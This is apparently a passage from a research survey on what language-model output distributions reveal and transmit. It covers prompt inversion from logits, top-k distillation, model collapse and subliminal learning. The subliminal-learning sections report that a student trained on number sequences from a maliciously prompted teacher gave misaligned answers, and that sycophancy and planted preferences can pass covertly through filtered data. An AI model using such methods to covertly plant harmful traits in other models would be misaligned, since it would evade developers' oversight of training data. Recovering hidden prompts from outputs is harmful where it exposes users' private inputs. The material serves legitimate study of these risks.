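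More recent work confirms that the text of a response alone can reveal a lot about the prompt. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a small model to generate text backwards, from the end of a response to the start of the prompt. Given one response to each of 100 prompts from Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, it reconstructed the prompts with a BLEU score of 63. The older text-only method scored 41 at best. The paper also reports an "exact match" of 65%, but this can't be the share of prompts reconstructed perfectly, because each of those would have a token F1 of 100 and the average F1 is only 64. The figure is therefore not comparable with the exact recovery rates above.

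### More steps or more tokens per step

Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, varied the number of steps and the number of visible logits separately. Their program has the target model's weights and searches for an input that reproduces the observed output. The target was TinyStories-33M, a very small model of children's stories, and the inputs were one to three random tokens. These are the percentages of inputs that the program recovered exactly:

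| Logits visible at each step | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | 0.7 | 3.1 | 9.1 | 16.7 |
| Top 1 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 26.1 | 69.0 |
| Top 10 | 34.7 | 55.1 | 86.2 | 89.3 |
| Top 100 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 | 93.3 |
| All 50,257 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 98.0 | 94.1 |

With a fixed budget of 100 logits, recovery is higher when the logits cover many tokens at one step than when they cover one token at many steps. Recovery was 69% with one logit from each of 100 steps, 86% with ten logits from each of ten steps, and 92% with 100 logits from a single step. Adding the other 50,157 logits raised recovery by 8 points when the program used one step, but by only 1 point when it used three.

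The top 100 tokens include unlikely ones, so a decoder's usual cutoffs may still reduce recovery. With one step, recovery was 55% for the top 25 and 77% for the top 50. The setup also favours probabilities over text, because a model is unlikely to repeat three random tokens, whereas a chat model often paraphrases a real question.

The failures in the table often occurred because the search missed the input, not because the output lacked information. With all the logits available, recovery fell from 99.9% to 94.1% as the program was given more steps, although extra output cannot remove information. When the program had only one token of text, 98% of the inputs it accepted as solutions were wrong, because many inputs lead to the same token. When it had the top two logits for that step, none of the inputs it accepted were wrong, though it found the input in only 4% of cases. Two precise numbers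 therefore seem to have been enough to identify such a short input, and the other logits mainly helped the program find it.

### How much one distribution contains

An inverter's performance can be converted into bits if it assigns probabilities to possible prompts. For a prompt X, an output Y and an inverter that gives the true prompt the probability q(X|Y),

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) − E[−log₂ q(X|Y)],

where I is the mutual information, H(X) is the entropy of the prompts and E is the average over many cases. Suppose that the prompt is one of 1,024 equally likely ones, which is 10 bits of entropy, and the inverter always gives the right one a probability of a quarter. Two bits of uncertainty remain, so the output must contain at least 8 bits about the prompt.

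Nobody knows the entropy of natural prompts precisely, but the entropy of random inputs is easy to calculate. Three tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,257 have an entropy of 47 bits. In a longer search, Skapars and colleagues recovered 100.0% of three-token inputs from a single output distribution from TinyStories-33M, so that distribution carried essentially all 47 bits, while one sampled token could carry at most 15.6 bits.

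Recovery fell to 14% for inputs of ten random tokens, and to zero for Qwen-2.5-3B, a larger model. Natural text was easier to recover. On TinyStories-33M, the program recovered 96% of children's story fragments of up to ten tokens, compared with 80% of random inputs of the same lengths.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of inverter. On the same random inputs, a trained inverter similar to that of Morris and colleagues recovered only 4%. Morris and colleagues found that an inverter with 738 million parameters scored 24% higher on BLEU than one with 60 million, while the size of the target model, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, hardly mattered. Trained inverters also depend on the model they were trained on. When Nazir and colleagues applied their Llama 2 inverter to Mistral 7B, a model from another company, the inverter had a token F1 of 38, compared with 61 for the text-only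 method.

In theory, a perfect inverter could recover the whole prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost never lead to the same final hidden state. The hidden state is a smooth function of the model's weights, and for any two different prompts, some setting of the weights gives them different hidden states. The settings that give them the same one therefore have probability zero under random initialisation, and the researchers show that ordinary training does not lead to those settings. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from hidden states to output distributions.

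The theorem assumes real numbers with unlimited precision. A hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers has 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of 32,000, that is enough to distinguish all sequences of up to about 4,400 tokens, but many current models accept far longer prompts. The theorem also gives no efficient way to recover the prompt from the last hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues recover prompts exactly, but they use the hidden states at every position, which lets them test one token at a time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) takes the same approach with GPT-2.

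Recovery from the last position alone is much less complete. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained inverters that take one hidden state from that position as input. The inverters recovered about half the words in 16-token Wikipedia passages and a smaller share in longer ones, although they usually recovered the general topic. In three of the four target models, the best results came from a layer in the first half of the network, well before the final layer that produces the probabilities.

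## Training student models on whole and truncated distributions

Reconstruction experiments show that low-probability tokens carry information about the prompt. To test whether these tokens are also useful for training another model, researchers train one student by distillation on the teacher's whole next-token distributions and another on truncated ones, then compare the two students.

### Dark knowledge

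The idea that unlikely answers are informative predates large language models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a picture of a BMW. A good image classifier might give "garbage truck" a very small probability, but still many times the probability of "carrot". The ratio between these two probabilities reflects what the classifier has learned about how things look, which the training label "BMW" doesn't include. Researchers often call this information "dark knowledge".

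The probabilities involved can be tiny. One handwritten 2 might have a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7, and another 2 might have the reverse. These numbers indicate which 2s look like 3s, but they have almost no effect on the loss. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide the logits of both teacher and student by a temperature T, which flattens the distributions. The loss is

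L = −T² Σᵢ tᵢ(T) ln pᵢ(T) − w ln p_y(1),

where tᵢ(T) and pᵢ(T) are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T, y is the correct label and w is a small weight. The factor T² makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. At a temperature of 20, the five tokens A to E from the first section would all have probabilities between 17% and 24%, so the student would have to match the logits of unlikely tokens about as closely as those of likely ones.

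On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained on the labels alone and 74 when the large network's probabilities were added as targets. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the label-only network was trained without any protection against overfitting, while the large network had several.

Another experiment is more convincing. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student still recognised all but 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they raised the constant that the network adds to the logit for "3", it missed only 14, though they chose the size of this adjustment using the test itself. The student must have learned about 3s from the probability that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. (Teachers can also pass on traits that have nothing to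 do with the training data, which the next section covers.)

Matching the tail closely did not always help. For a very small student, with 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked better than higher ones, which give more weight to the least likely labels. Training barely constrains the teacher's logits for those labels, so they may be noisy, and a small student may do better to ignore them.

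### Two faults of top-k distillation

Top-k distillation withholds the tail from the student. Anshumann and colleagues found that it also inflates the probabilities of the top tokens.

With the full distribution, the gradient of the loss for token i's logit is pᵢ − tᵢ, which is zero when student and teacher agree. If the developer keeps only a set K of tokens and treats the rest as zero, the gradient becomes

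(Σⱼ∈K tⱼ) pᵢ − tᵢ.

In the five-token example with k = 2, the top two probabilities sum to 0.991. The gradient for A is zero when the student gives it a probability of 0.873 / 0.991 = 88.1%, slightly more than the teacher's 87.3%. The target for C, D and E is zero, so training keeps pushing their probabilities down. The inflation is much greater when the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens. If the top k tokens hold only half the probability, the student learns to give each of them twice the teacher's probability.

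Anshumann and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter students on web text, using a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The calibration error in this table is the average gap between a student's confidence and its accuracy.

| Teacher probabilities used at each position | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 2.81 | 1.2% |
| Top 12 | 2.87 | 4.7% |
| Top 50 | 2.80 | 2.2% |
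| Top 50 plus a "ghost token" | 2.77 | 0.4% |
| Top 300 | 2.76 | 1.5% |
| About 12, drawn at random | 2.75 | 0.8% |
| All | 2.75 | 0.7% |

Top-k distillation with 12 tokens was worse than training without a teacher. The ghost token helps separate the effect of inflation from that of missing detail in the tail. It represents all tokens outside the top k, and both teacher and student assign it the remaining probability. This stops the inflation, but the student still learns nothing about which tail tokens are more likely than others. The ghost token closed 59% of the gap between ordinary training and full distillation, compared with 5% for plain top-50. Inflation therefore seems to account for more of the gap, and the missing tail detail probably accounts for much of the rest.

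The researchers' own solution is to draw tokens at random from the teacher's distribution and give each one a target equal to its share of the draws. With 50 draws, C would appear at about a quarter of positions like the one in the example, usually once, which gives it a target of 2%. At the other positions its target would be zero. The average target is 0.59%, the same as the teacher's probability. The targets are therefore unbiased, and errors at individual positions tend to cancel out over many positions.

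About 12 distinct tokens per position were enough to match full distillation. The resulting gradient was at an angle of 4° to the full-distillation gradient, compared with 58° for the top 12 tokens and 30° for the top 300. Training was 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as full distillation and at most about 10% slower than ordinary training.

The results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter student of Llama 3 8B, trained on 100 billion tokens. Full distillation gave a loss of 2.34, random sampling 2.35, ordinary training 2.37 and the top 12 tokens 2.50. The top-12 student still scored higher than the ordinary one on language-understanding tests (56.6 against 55.6), while the random-sampling student scored 57.5. Truncation evidently harms a student's probabilities more than its ability to pick the right answer.

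The advantage in loss also depends on the amount of training. When the researchers trained the 300-million-parameter student on 100 billion tokens instead of 10 billion, ordinary training, random sampling and full distillation all reached a loss of 2.48. This fits the first section's point that one-hot targets partly even out over many texts. The distilled students still scored about one point higher on the tests.

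### Renormalising both distributions

Another common version of top-k distillation rescales both the teacher's and the student's top k probabilities to sum to 1, then compares them. This avoids pushing the student's tail towards zero. But Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes*, prove that it leaves the total probability of the tail uncontrolled:

1. The rescaled probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits of the kept tokens.
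2. Subtracting the same number from all of those logits leaves the gaps unchanged, but moves probability from the head to the tail.
3. The loss is therefore constant in that direction, and its gradient there is exactly zero.

In the five-token example, the teacher's probabilities for A and B rescale to 0.881 and 0.119. Suppose the student's logits for A and B are both 4.3 lower than the teacher's, so that it gives A a probability of 0.5285, B 0.0715, and the other three tokens a total of 0.4, compared with the teacher's 0.009. The student's probabilities for A and B also rescale to 0.881 and 0.119, so the loss on the rescaled probabilities is zero, although the KL divergence between the full distributions is at least 0.46 nats.

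More generally, the full gradient equals the truncated gradient plus a term that depends on the teacher's and student's tails, and top-k training omits that term. The loss therefore does nothing to move the student's total tail probability back towards the teacher's. The tail can still grow or shrink as a side effect, because each update changes weights that all positions share.

Khanbayov and Kurban trained 1-billion-parameter student models to imitate Llama 3.1 8B for 500 steps. The teacher gave 2.2% of its probability to tokens outside its top 256. A student trained on the renormalised top 256 ended up giving those tokens 7.8%, compared with 4.7% for one trained on the full distribution. The average gap from the teacher roughly doubled with the truncated distribution and fell slightly with the full one. Much of the excess probability went to common word fragments such as "re" and "un".

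Most standard recipes add a cross-entropy term, the ordinary loss for predicting the actual next token. Adding this term reduced the top-256 student's tail to 5.4%, compared with 4.7% for full distillation, so the difference between the two methods fell to about a quarter of what it had been. The truncated student was still further from the teacher after training than before it.

In these runs, the choice of teacher and student affected the KL divergence from the teacher more than k did. With k at 64, the divergence on new text ranged from 0.43 to 0.83 nats across three pairs of Qwen3 models. For the pair with the highest divergence, raising k to 1,024 reduced it only to 0.73.

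Truncation can do much more harm in on-policy distillation, where the student generates the text and the teacher supplies target probabilities for it, than in training on existing text. At positions where the teacher's entropy was above the median, a student trained on the top 100 tokens had a divergence of 4.03 nats, compared with 0.59 for full distillation. At the other positions, the divergence was 0.45 nats with truncation and 0.42 with full distillation.

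In two Qwen3 teacher-student pairs, students trained on only the teacher's top 1,024 tokens predicted new text slightly better than students trained on the full distribution. In a Gemma 3 pair, truncation clearly hurt, raising perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) from 14.3 to 15.4. The Gemma teacher typically had 1.2% of its probability outside the top 1,024 tokens, compared with about 0.05% for the Qwen3 teachers. This may explain the difference, but the researchers tested only five pairs. Earlier studies also disagree about whether truncation does harm. Khanbayov and Kurban predicted that keeping fewer tokens would work best where the teacher ranks its tail tokens inconsistently, but in all three of their settings, the student kept getting closer to the teacher as the number of tokens kept rose to 4,096.

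Developers who have the teacher's weights can store its final hidden state instead and recompute every probability during training. For Qwen3-8B, the hidden state takes 8,192 bytes per position, compared with 303,872 for all the logits and 1,536 for the top 256. According to Khanbayov and Kurban, the Chinese company DeepSeek already does this.

### Correcting for the tail in on-policy distillation

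On-policy distillation often uses the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability rather than the teacher's. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) show in *ResOPD* that truncation distorts this loss too. If developers leave the tail out of the sum without rescaling, the loss is lowest when the student gives each kept token 1/e, or 37%, of the teacher's probability. In the five-token example, A would fall to 32% and B to 4%, leaving 64% on the tail.

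An unbiased alternative is to use only the token the student drew, but the gradients are then very noisy. HETS, a hybrid method, computes the contribution of the top k tokens exactly and adds a correction only when the student draws a token from the tail. Even if the top tokens cover 98.4% of the probability, a 30,000-token response will contain more than 460 corrections, and each has to compensate for all the positions that have none.

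ResOPD makes the corrections smaller. The teacher sends its top k probabilities and the probability of the drawn token. Both models' total tail probabilities follow by subtraction, so ResOPD can treat the tail as a single extra token, like the ghost token, and compute its contribution at every position. The gradient estimate is

g = g_coarse + J(G − μ),

where g_coarse is the exact gradient for the top k tokens and the extra token, J is 1 if the student drew a tail token and 0 otherwise, G is the drawn token's contribution, and μ is the contribution that the extra token predicted.

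For example, suppose the student draws from the tail 1% of the time, the average contribution of those draws is 5, and the prediction is 4. HETS adds 5 on average at 1% of positions, or 0.05 per position. ResOPD adds 0.04 at every position and another 1 on average at 1% of positions, which also comes to 0.05 per position. Both are unbiased, but ResOPD varies less as long as the prediction is a better estimate than zero.

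With k = 4, ResOPD reduced the variance of the gradient by 52–75% compared with using only the drawn token, while HETS reduced it by 27–56%. Yang and colleagues then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with a 27-billion-parameter teacher and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 42.9% |
| Drawn token only | 44.0% |
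| Top k only | 44.8% |
| HETS | 45.7% |
| Top k plus one token for the tail | 48.2% |
| ResOPD | 50.1% |
| Teacher | 74.0% |

Adding a single token for the tail's total probability produced most of the improvement over top-k training, even though it carried no information about individual tail tokens. Anshumann and colleagues found a similar result with the ghost token. The tail's total probability seems to matter more for training a student than how that probability is distributed among the tail tokens.

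The further gain from ResOPD's correction is less certain. Averaged over training, ResOPD scored 47.96 and the method with one token for the tail scored 47.94. A variant with about half of ResOPD's variance led at two earlier checkpoints but ended at 46.3%. ResOPD's lead over HETS after one pass through the data was also largest at k = 32, where the correction should matter least in theory. The main runs removed unlikely tokens from the student's own text, so the guarantee of unbiasedness did not strictly apply. However, ResOPD also led HETS after one pass without this truncation, 47.9% to 45.2%.

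### Repeated training on generated text

A model trained on another model's text gets only the sampled tokens, not their probabilities. One round of this training can lose rare content, and repeated rounds make the loss worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes this process, called model collapse. If an event has a probability of one in a million, a million independent samples will miss it about 37% of the time. A model that copies the sample's frequencies exactly will then give the event a probability of zero, and models later trained on its output cannot recover it. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) points out that truncation sampling speeds up this loss.

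Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, over successive generations, each trained on text generated by the one before. Later generations produced more of the text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Keeping 10% of the original data reduced the damage to a minor loss of performance. The experiment is limited evidence about sampling because the researchers generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability sequences and so neglects the tail by design. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that the model's perplexity on real text rose at first but then levelled off, so the model had not collapsed by several of the eight definitions of model collapse they found in the literature. They consider it unrealistic for developers to throw away all real data, but they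 take the threat to the tails seriously.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping the real data by training language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. The loss rose when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or fell when the text was added to the existing data. They also proved for linear models that the error stays bounded if data accumulate. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic, concluding that mixing in real data does not generally remove the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two results are compatible, since an error can stay bounded and still be larger than with real data alone.

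A stable average loss can also hide damage to rare content. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still varied major features but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) measured rare content directly by counting how many of the rarer words in the first training text remained in later ones. One series of models used counts to predict each word from the preceding two, and another used OPT-125m.

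| New human text in each generation | Rare words left, word-count model (12 generations) | Rare words left, OPT-125m (10 generations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

For the word-count models, random sampling alone predicted these figures almost exactly. OPT-125m kept more, probably because each generation started again from the original pretrained weights. In a separate test on recent research abstracts, OPT-125m trained on a mix with 30% human text had a loss 0.48 nats higher per rare word and 0.21 nats higher per common word than when trained on human text alone. Including human text therefore slows the disappearance of the tail but does not fully prevent it.

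Selecting likely text is much more harmful than sampling. When Le kept only the half of OPT-125m's samples that the model rated most likely, 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% for a random half. A filter that favoured rare words left the word-count model with 56% of them instead of 20%, but it also kept the errors around those words, and perplexity on human text rose twelvefold instead of about eightfold.

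## Traits passed from teacher to student through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire a trait that its training data never mentions. In the best-known example, a language model told to love owls writes lists of numbers. A second copy of the model, trained only on those lists, starts to name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a version in April 2026. Researchers have since disagreed about which tokens carry the trait and whether the effect depends on one training method.

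### The number experiment

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the standard procedure in four steps:

1. The teacher receives a system prompt such as "You love cats" and continues short lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every completion that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
3. The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trains on about 10,000 of the remaining completions without the system prompt.
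4. The student answers 50 versions of a question about its favourite animal, and the researchers count how often it names the teacher's.

The student trains only on numbers sampled from the teacher, not on the teacher's probabilities. According to Nief and colleagues, the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B it did so for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

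Number sequences can also pass on harmful behaviour. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, gave a Qwen teacher a malicious system prompt and trained a student on its numbers. The student then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.5% of the time, compared with 0% before training. A Llama student trained the same way did so only 0.6% of the time. Results for animals varied greatly between runs. Qwen named owls 1.1% of the time before training and 30.7% on average afterwards, with a standard deviation of 15.7 points over three runs. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, note that the effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or chains of thought instead of numbers.

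A proper control for testing whether a trait came from the teacher is a student trained on numbers from a teacher with no preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training on data from such a teacher can also shift the probability of a trait, so comparing the student with the untrained model is not enough.

### The role of a shared base model

The original study found that a trait passes through numbers only if teacher and student start from the same model. Liu and colleagues tested this with three models. Each student trained on the 10,000 sequences, out of 40,000 from a given teacher, that should have carried the most signal for that student. These are the rates at which the students then named owls:

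| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Qwen and Llama each named owls about 1% of the time before training, so almost nothing passed between different models.

A theorem in the original paper helps explain why. As Madl (2026) states it in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, if teacher and student share their initial weights, a gradient step on any teacher output either moves the student towards the teacher or is orthogonal to that direction. To sketch the proof, let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J describe how the outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ. If the student minimises the squared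 difference, its first step is proportional to the average of JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ is proportional to the average of ‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative and is zero only if the teacher's change had no first-order effect on the outputs that the student copies.

If the teacher's weight change Δ was one small gradient step that strengthened a trait, the student's step must strengthen the trait too. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, its liking for owls is a + 2b, and its number output is 3a − b. One gradient step moves the teacher's weights by (0.1, 0.2), which raises its liking for owls by 0.5 and its number output by 0.1. A student trained to copy the number output moves its weights by (0.03, −0.01). It then matches the teacher's number output exactly, but its liking for owls rises by only 0.01, which is 2% of the teacher's increase, because one output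 cannot determine two weights. If the student also had to match a second, independent output, it would recover the full increase.

This distortion may be one reason the effect usually needs tens of thousands of examples. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem and shows that correcting for the distortion (the factor JᵀJ in the derivation above) substantially improves the direction the student recovers.

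Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier, and Madl repeated the experiment. The network has ten outputs for the digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classifies real digits well above chance. In this setting, the angle between the student's first update and the teacher's Δ predicted how much would transfer, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

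However, the theorem does not directly cover the owl experiment, because a teacher with a system prompt has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero. Blank and colleagues address this case by showing that the system prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations. When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Students trained on the unmodified numbers developed a similar vector, and resetting it removed more than half of the trait. The vector's effect on number predictions can be specific to one model, which would explain why other models fail to pick up the trait. For example, adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting numbers written by a biased Qwen.

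Traits can also pass between models that don't share a starting point. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of experiments with small models for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students still exceeded every control, far more than expected by chance, but the median increase among them was only 0.8 points. The strongest of these cases often needed so much training that the student became a worse language model.

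Transfer between model families is easier when the data consist of ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday instructions, and filters remove every answer that refers to the object of the teacher's preference. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that such data still contain faint traces of the preference, which human readers and language models can often identify.

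### Token entanglement

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose that the trait passes from teacher to student through the output layer. Because of the softmax bottleneck, a model cannot adjust every logit independently. In the five-token model from the section on mathematical results, A has the vector (3, 0) and B has (2, 0), so a change in the hidden state that raises A's logit by 3 also raises B's by 2. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled, and suggest that "owl" is entangled with certain numbers, such as "087". A teacher that likes owls would then write these numbers slightly more often, and a student that learned to do the same would come to like owls.

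To find the entangled numbers, the researchers told Qwen to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the most probable numbers among the low-probability answer tokens. They then told the model to love a number instead. "You love the number 23" raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. This worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning, and the two methods tended to succeed with the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in data from teachers that liked that animal.

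These results show an association between numbers and animals, but they do not show that the output layer causes it. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of link that the word "entanglement" can cover:

- The model's probabilities for the animal and the number rise and fall together.
- Their output vectors point in similar directions.
- The animal can be read from a hidden state.
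- That hidden state controls the answer.

Evidence for one does not establish the others. The measurement is also harder in models that split a number into several tokens. In two Qwen models, the association seemed to change sign, but not in comparisons limited to numbers with the same token count.

If entangled numbers are usually unlikely, removing unlikely tokens from the teacher's samples should stop the trait from passing to the student. Zur and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 nano and a preference for owls. When the teacher could write only tokens with a probability of at least 5%, the success rate of subliminal learning fell from 60% to about 28%. Low-probability tokens therefore seem to contribute, but nearly half of the effect remained despite the strict cutoff. At most 20 of the 1,000 possible three-digit numbers can have a probability of 5% or more, so the cutoff must also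 have removed many ordinary choices. This would have made the data less varied, which could weaken transfer even if the rare numbers carried no special signal.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that entanglement is not the full explanation. According to Blank and colleagues, students in that study acquired the trait even when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled with it.

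The geometry of the output layer does determine how much of a teacher's preference for a single token leaks to a student when the distillation loss excludes that token. When Madl excluded a target such as a company's name, the students' probability for it still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its previous level. The teacher had also raised the probabilities of tokens with similar output vectors, and the students copied those. The leakage almost disappeared when Madl made the target's output vector orthogonal to its neighbours, while random changes of the same size had no such effect.

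Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, is a more complex trait and transferred differently. Students also learned it, even though the training loss excluded words that mark agreement or correction. They acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, mainly through the inner layers of the network.

### Divergence tokens

Schrodi and colleagues locate the signal at "divergence tokens", the positions in a number sequence where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. If a teacher without a preference gives "4" a probability of 34% and "6" a probability of 33%, a slight preference for owls could reverse their order. At most other positions, the choice stays the same because one digit is clearly the most likely or the bias moves all the candidates together.

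Two studies tested this by changing which tokens counted in the student's loss. Training on the divergence tokens alone preserved the transfer. Liu and colleagues found that leaving those tokens out weakened the transfer, while Nief and colleagues found that it eliminated the transfer. In both cases, a minority of positions carries most of the usable signal, though the tokens at those positions need not be improbable.

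Liu and colleagues looked for the same concentration in the teacher's probabilities. They define the preference gap of a response r to a prompt p as

G(p, r) = log P(r | biased prompt, p) − average of log P(r | neutral prompt, p),

where the average is over several neutral system prompts. A positive gap means that the response is more likely from a biased teacher than from a neutral one. For responses that the biased teacher writes, the expected gap equals the average KL divergence between the biased and neutral distributions. It is therefore positive whenever the bias changes the distribution at all, although single responses can have negative gaps.

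The gap is a sum over tokens, so the researchers could check how evenly it was spread. The five tokens with the largest contributions made up 71% of the total absolute gap in sequences from the malicious teacher, and 67% in sequences from the owl-loving one. The sequences were about 40 tokens long, so five tokens would make up about 12% if all contributed equally. Picking the largest five after the fact makes some concentration inevitable, but the observed shares are well above what that alone would produce if, for example, contributions followed an exponential distribution, where the top five of 40 would make up 37% on average. Positive and negative contributions both count towards the total, so some of these tokens may have pointed away from the trait. The researchers also did not train students with those five tokens removed.

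Another experiment links the gap to behaviour. Liu and colleagues took 60,000 number sequences from a Qwen teacher, ranked them by how much more likely an owl-loving model was to write them, and trained one student on each sixth of the data:

| Sixth of the data, by preference gap | Students' rate of naming owls |
|---|---|
| Highest | 15.7% |
| 2 | 16.3% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 0.1% |
| Lowest | 0.1% |

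In this experiment, researchers could give a student a preference for owls by selecting the right numbers from a teacher that preferred cats. A related method, logit-linear selection, needs no biased text. It searches an existing collection of paired answers for pairs where a system prompt that gives the model a trait would strengthen its preference for the better-rated answer. Feng and colleagues used such pairs to make a small OLMo model talk about owls. The student thus learns a statistical pattern in the data as a whole, which ordinary sources can contain by chance.

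The same pattern is barely detectable in single sequences, where the gap correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with how far one training step on the sequence moved the student towards the trait. When Liu and colleagues divided the data into ten groups and trained a student on each for 200 steps, the groups' average gaps predicted the movement much better (0.77 to 0.85). Averaging alone would raise the correlation, but the result is consistent with many small effects adding up.

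### The dispute over LoRA

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀, the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α sets the size of the addition. The number r is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, LoRA with rank 8 trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

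Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA). In their experiments with Qwen, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and weak at very low and high ranks. Preferences for cats transferred best at rank 8, and those for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, produced no transfer in their experiments or in those of Blank and colleagues. The AI agents in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery* (2026) independently observed the same rise and fall with rank.

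Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the system prompt. A student trained to like wolves at rank 8, with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT", named wolves 98% of the time under the same prompt but only 1% under Qwen's default prompt. In students trained with the default prompt, switching on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, and switching them off at that word removed most of it. These students seem to have learned to associate the preference with text that was present throughout training.

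Feng (2026), *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, was the first reply, a month later. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, but with their choice of α, lower ranks need higher rates. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, low ranks no longer gave weak results. Feng and colleagues then confirmed this in a larger study. After training on 25,800 examples from a teacher that favored cats, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

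That gap closed when students were given 500,000 different examples. Fully fine-tuned students and students at every rank tested then acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset was much less effective. At high ranks, 40 passes through 10,000 examples produced less transfer than two passes through 25,800. Feng suggests that new sequences add new divergence tokens, while repetition adds none, and that only the true trait fits all of them. Tang and colleagues demonstrated transfer in a small Pythia model with full fine-tuning and plain gradient descent. Their result also counts against a claim by Blank and colleagues that transfer requires an optimiser that adapts its step size for each weight.

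The evidence therefore rules out the strong claim that LoRA causes subliminal learning. The original finding still matters in practice, because with 10,000 examples and common settings, the choice of rank can decide whether a trait passes on. In each case, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherently, so their figures show what is possible more than what a developer should expect. The replies do not refute the claim that transfer depends on the system prompt. Consistent with that claim, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* found that a longer system prompt, used in both training and testing, made the effect much stronger, even in Llama 3 models that had shown little of it.

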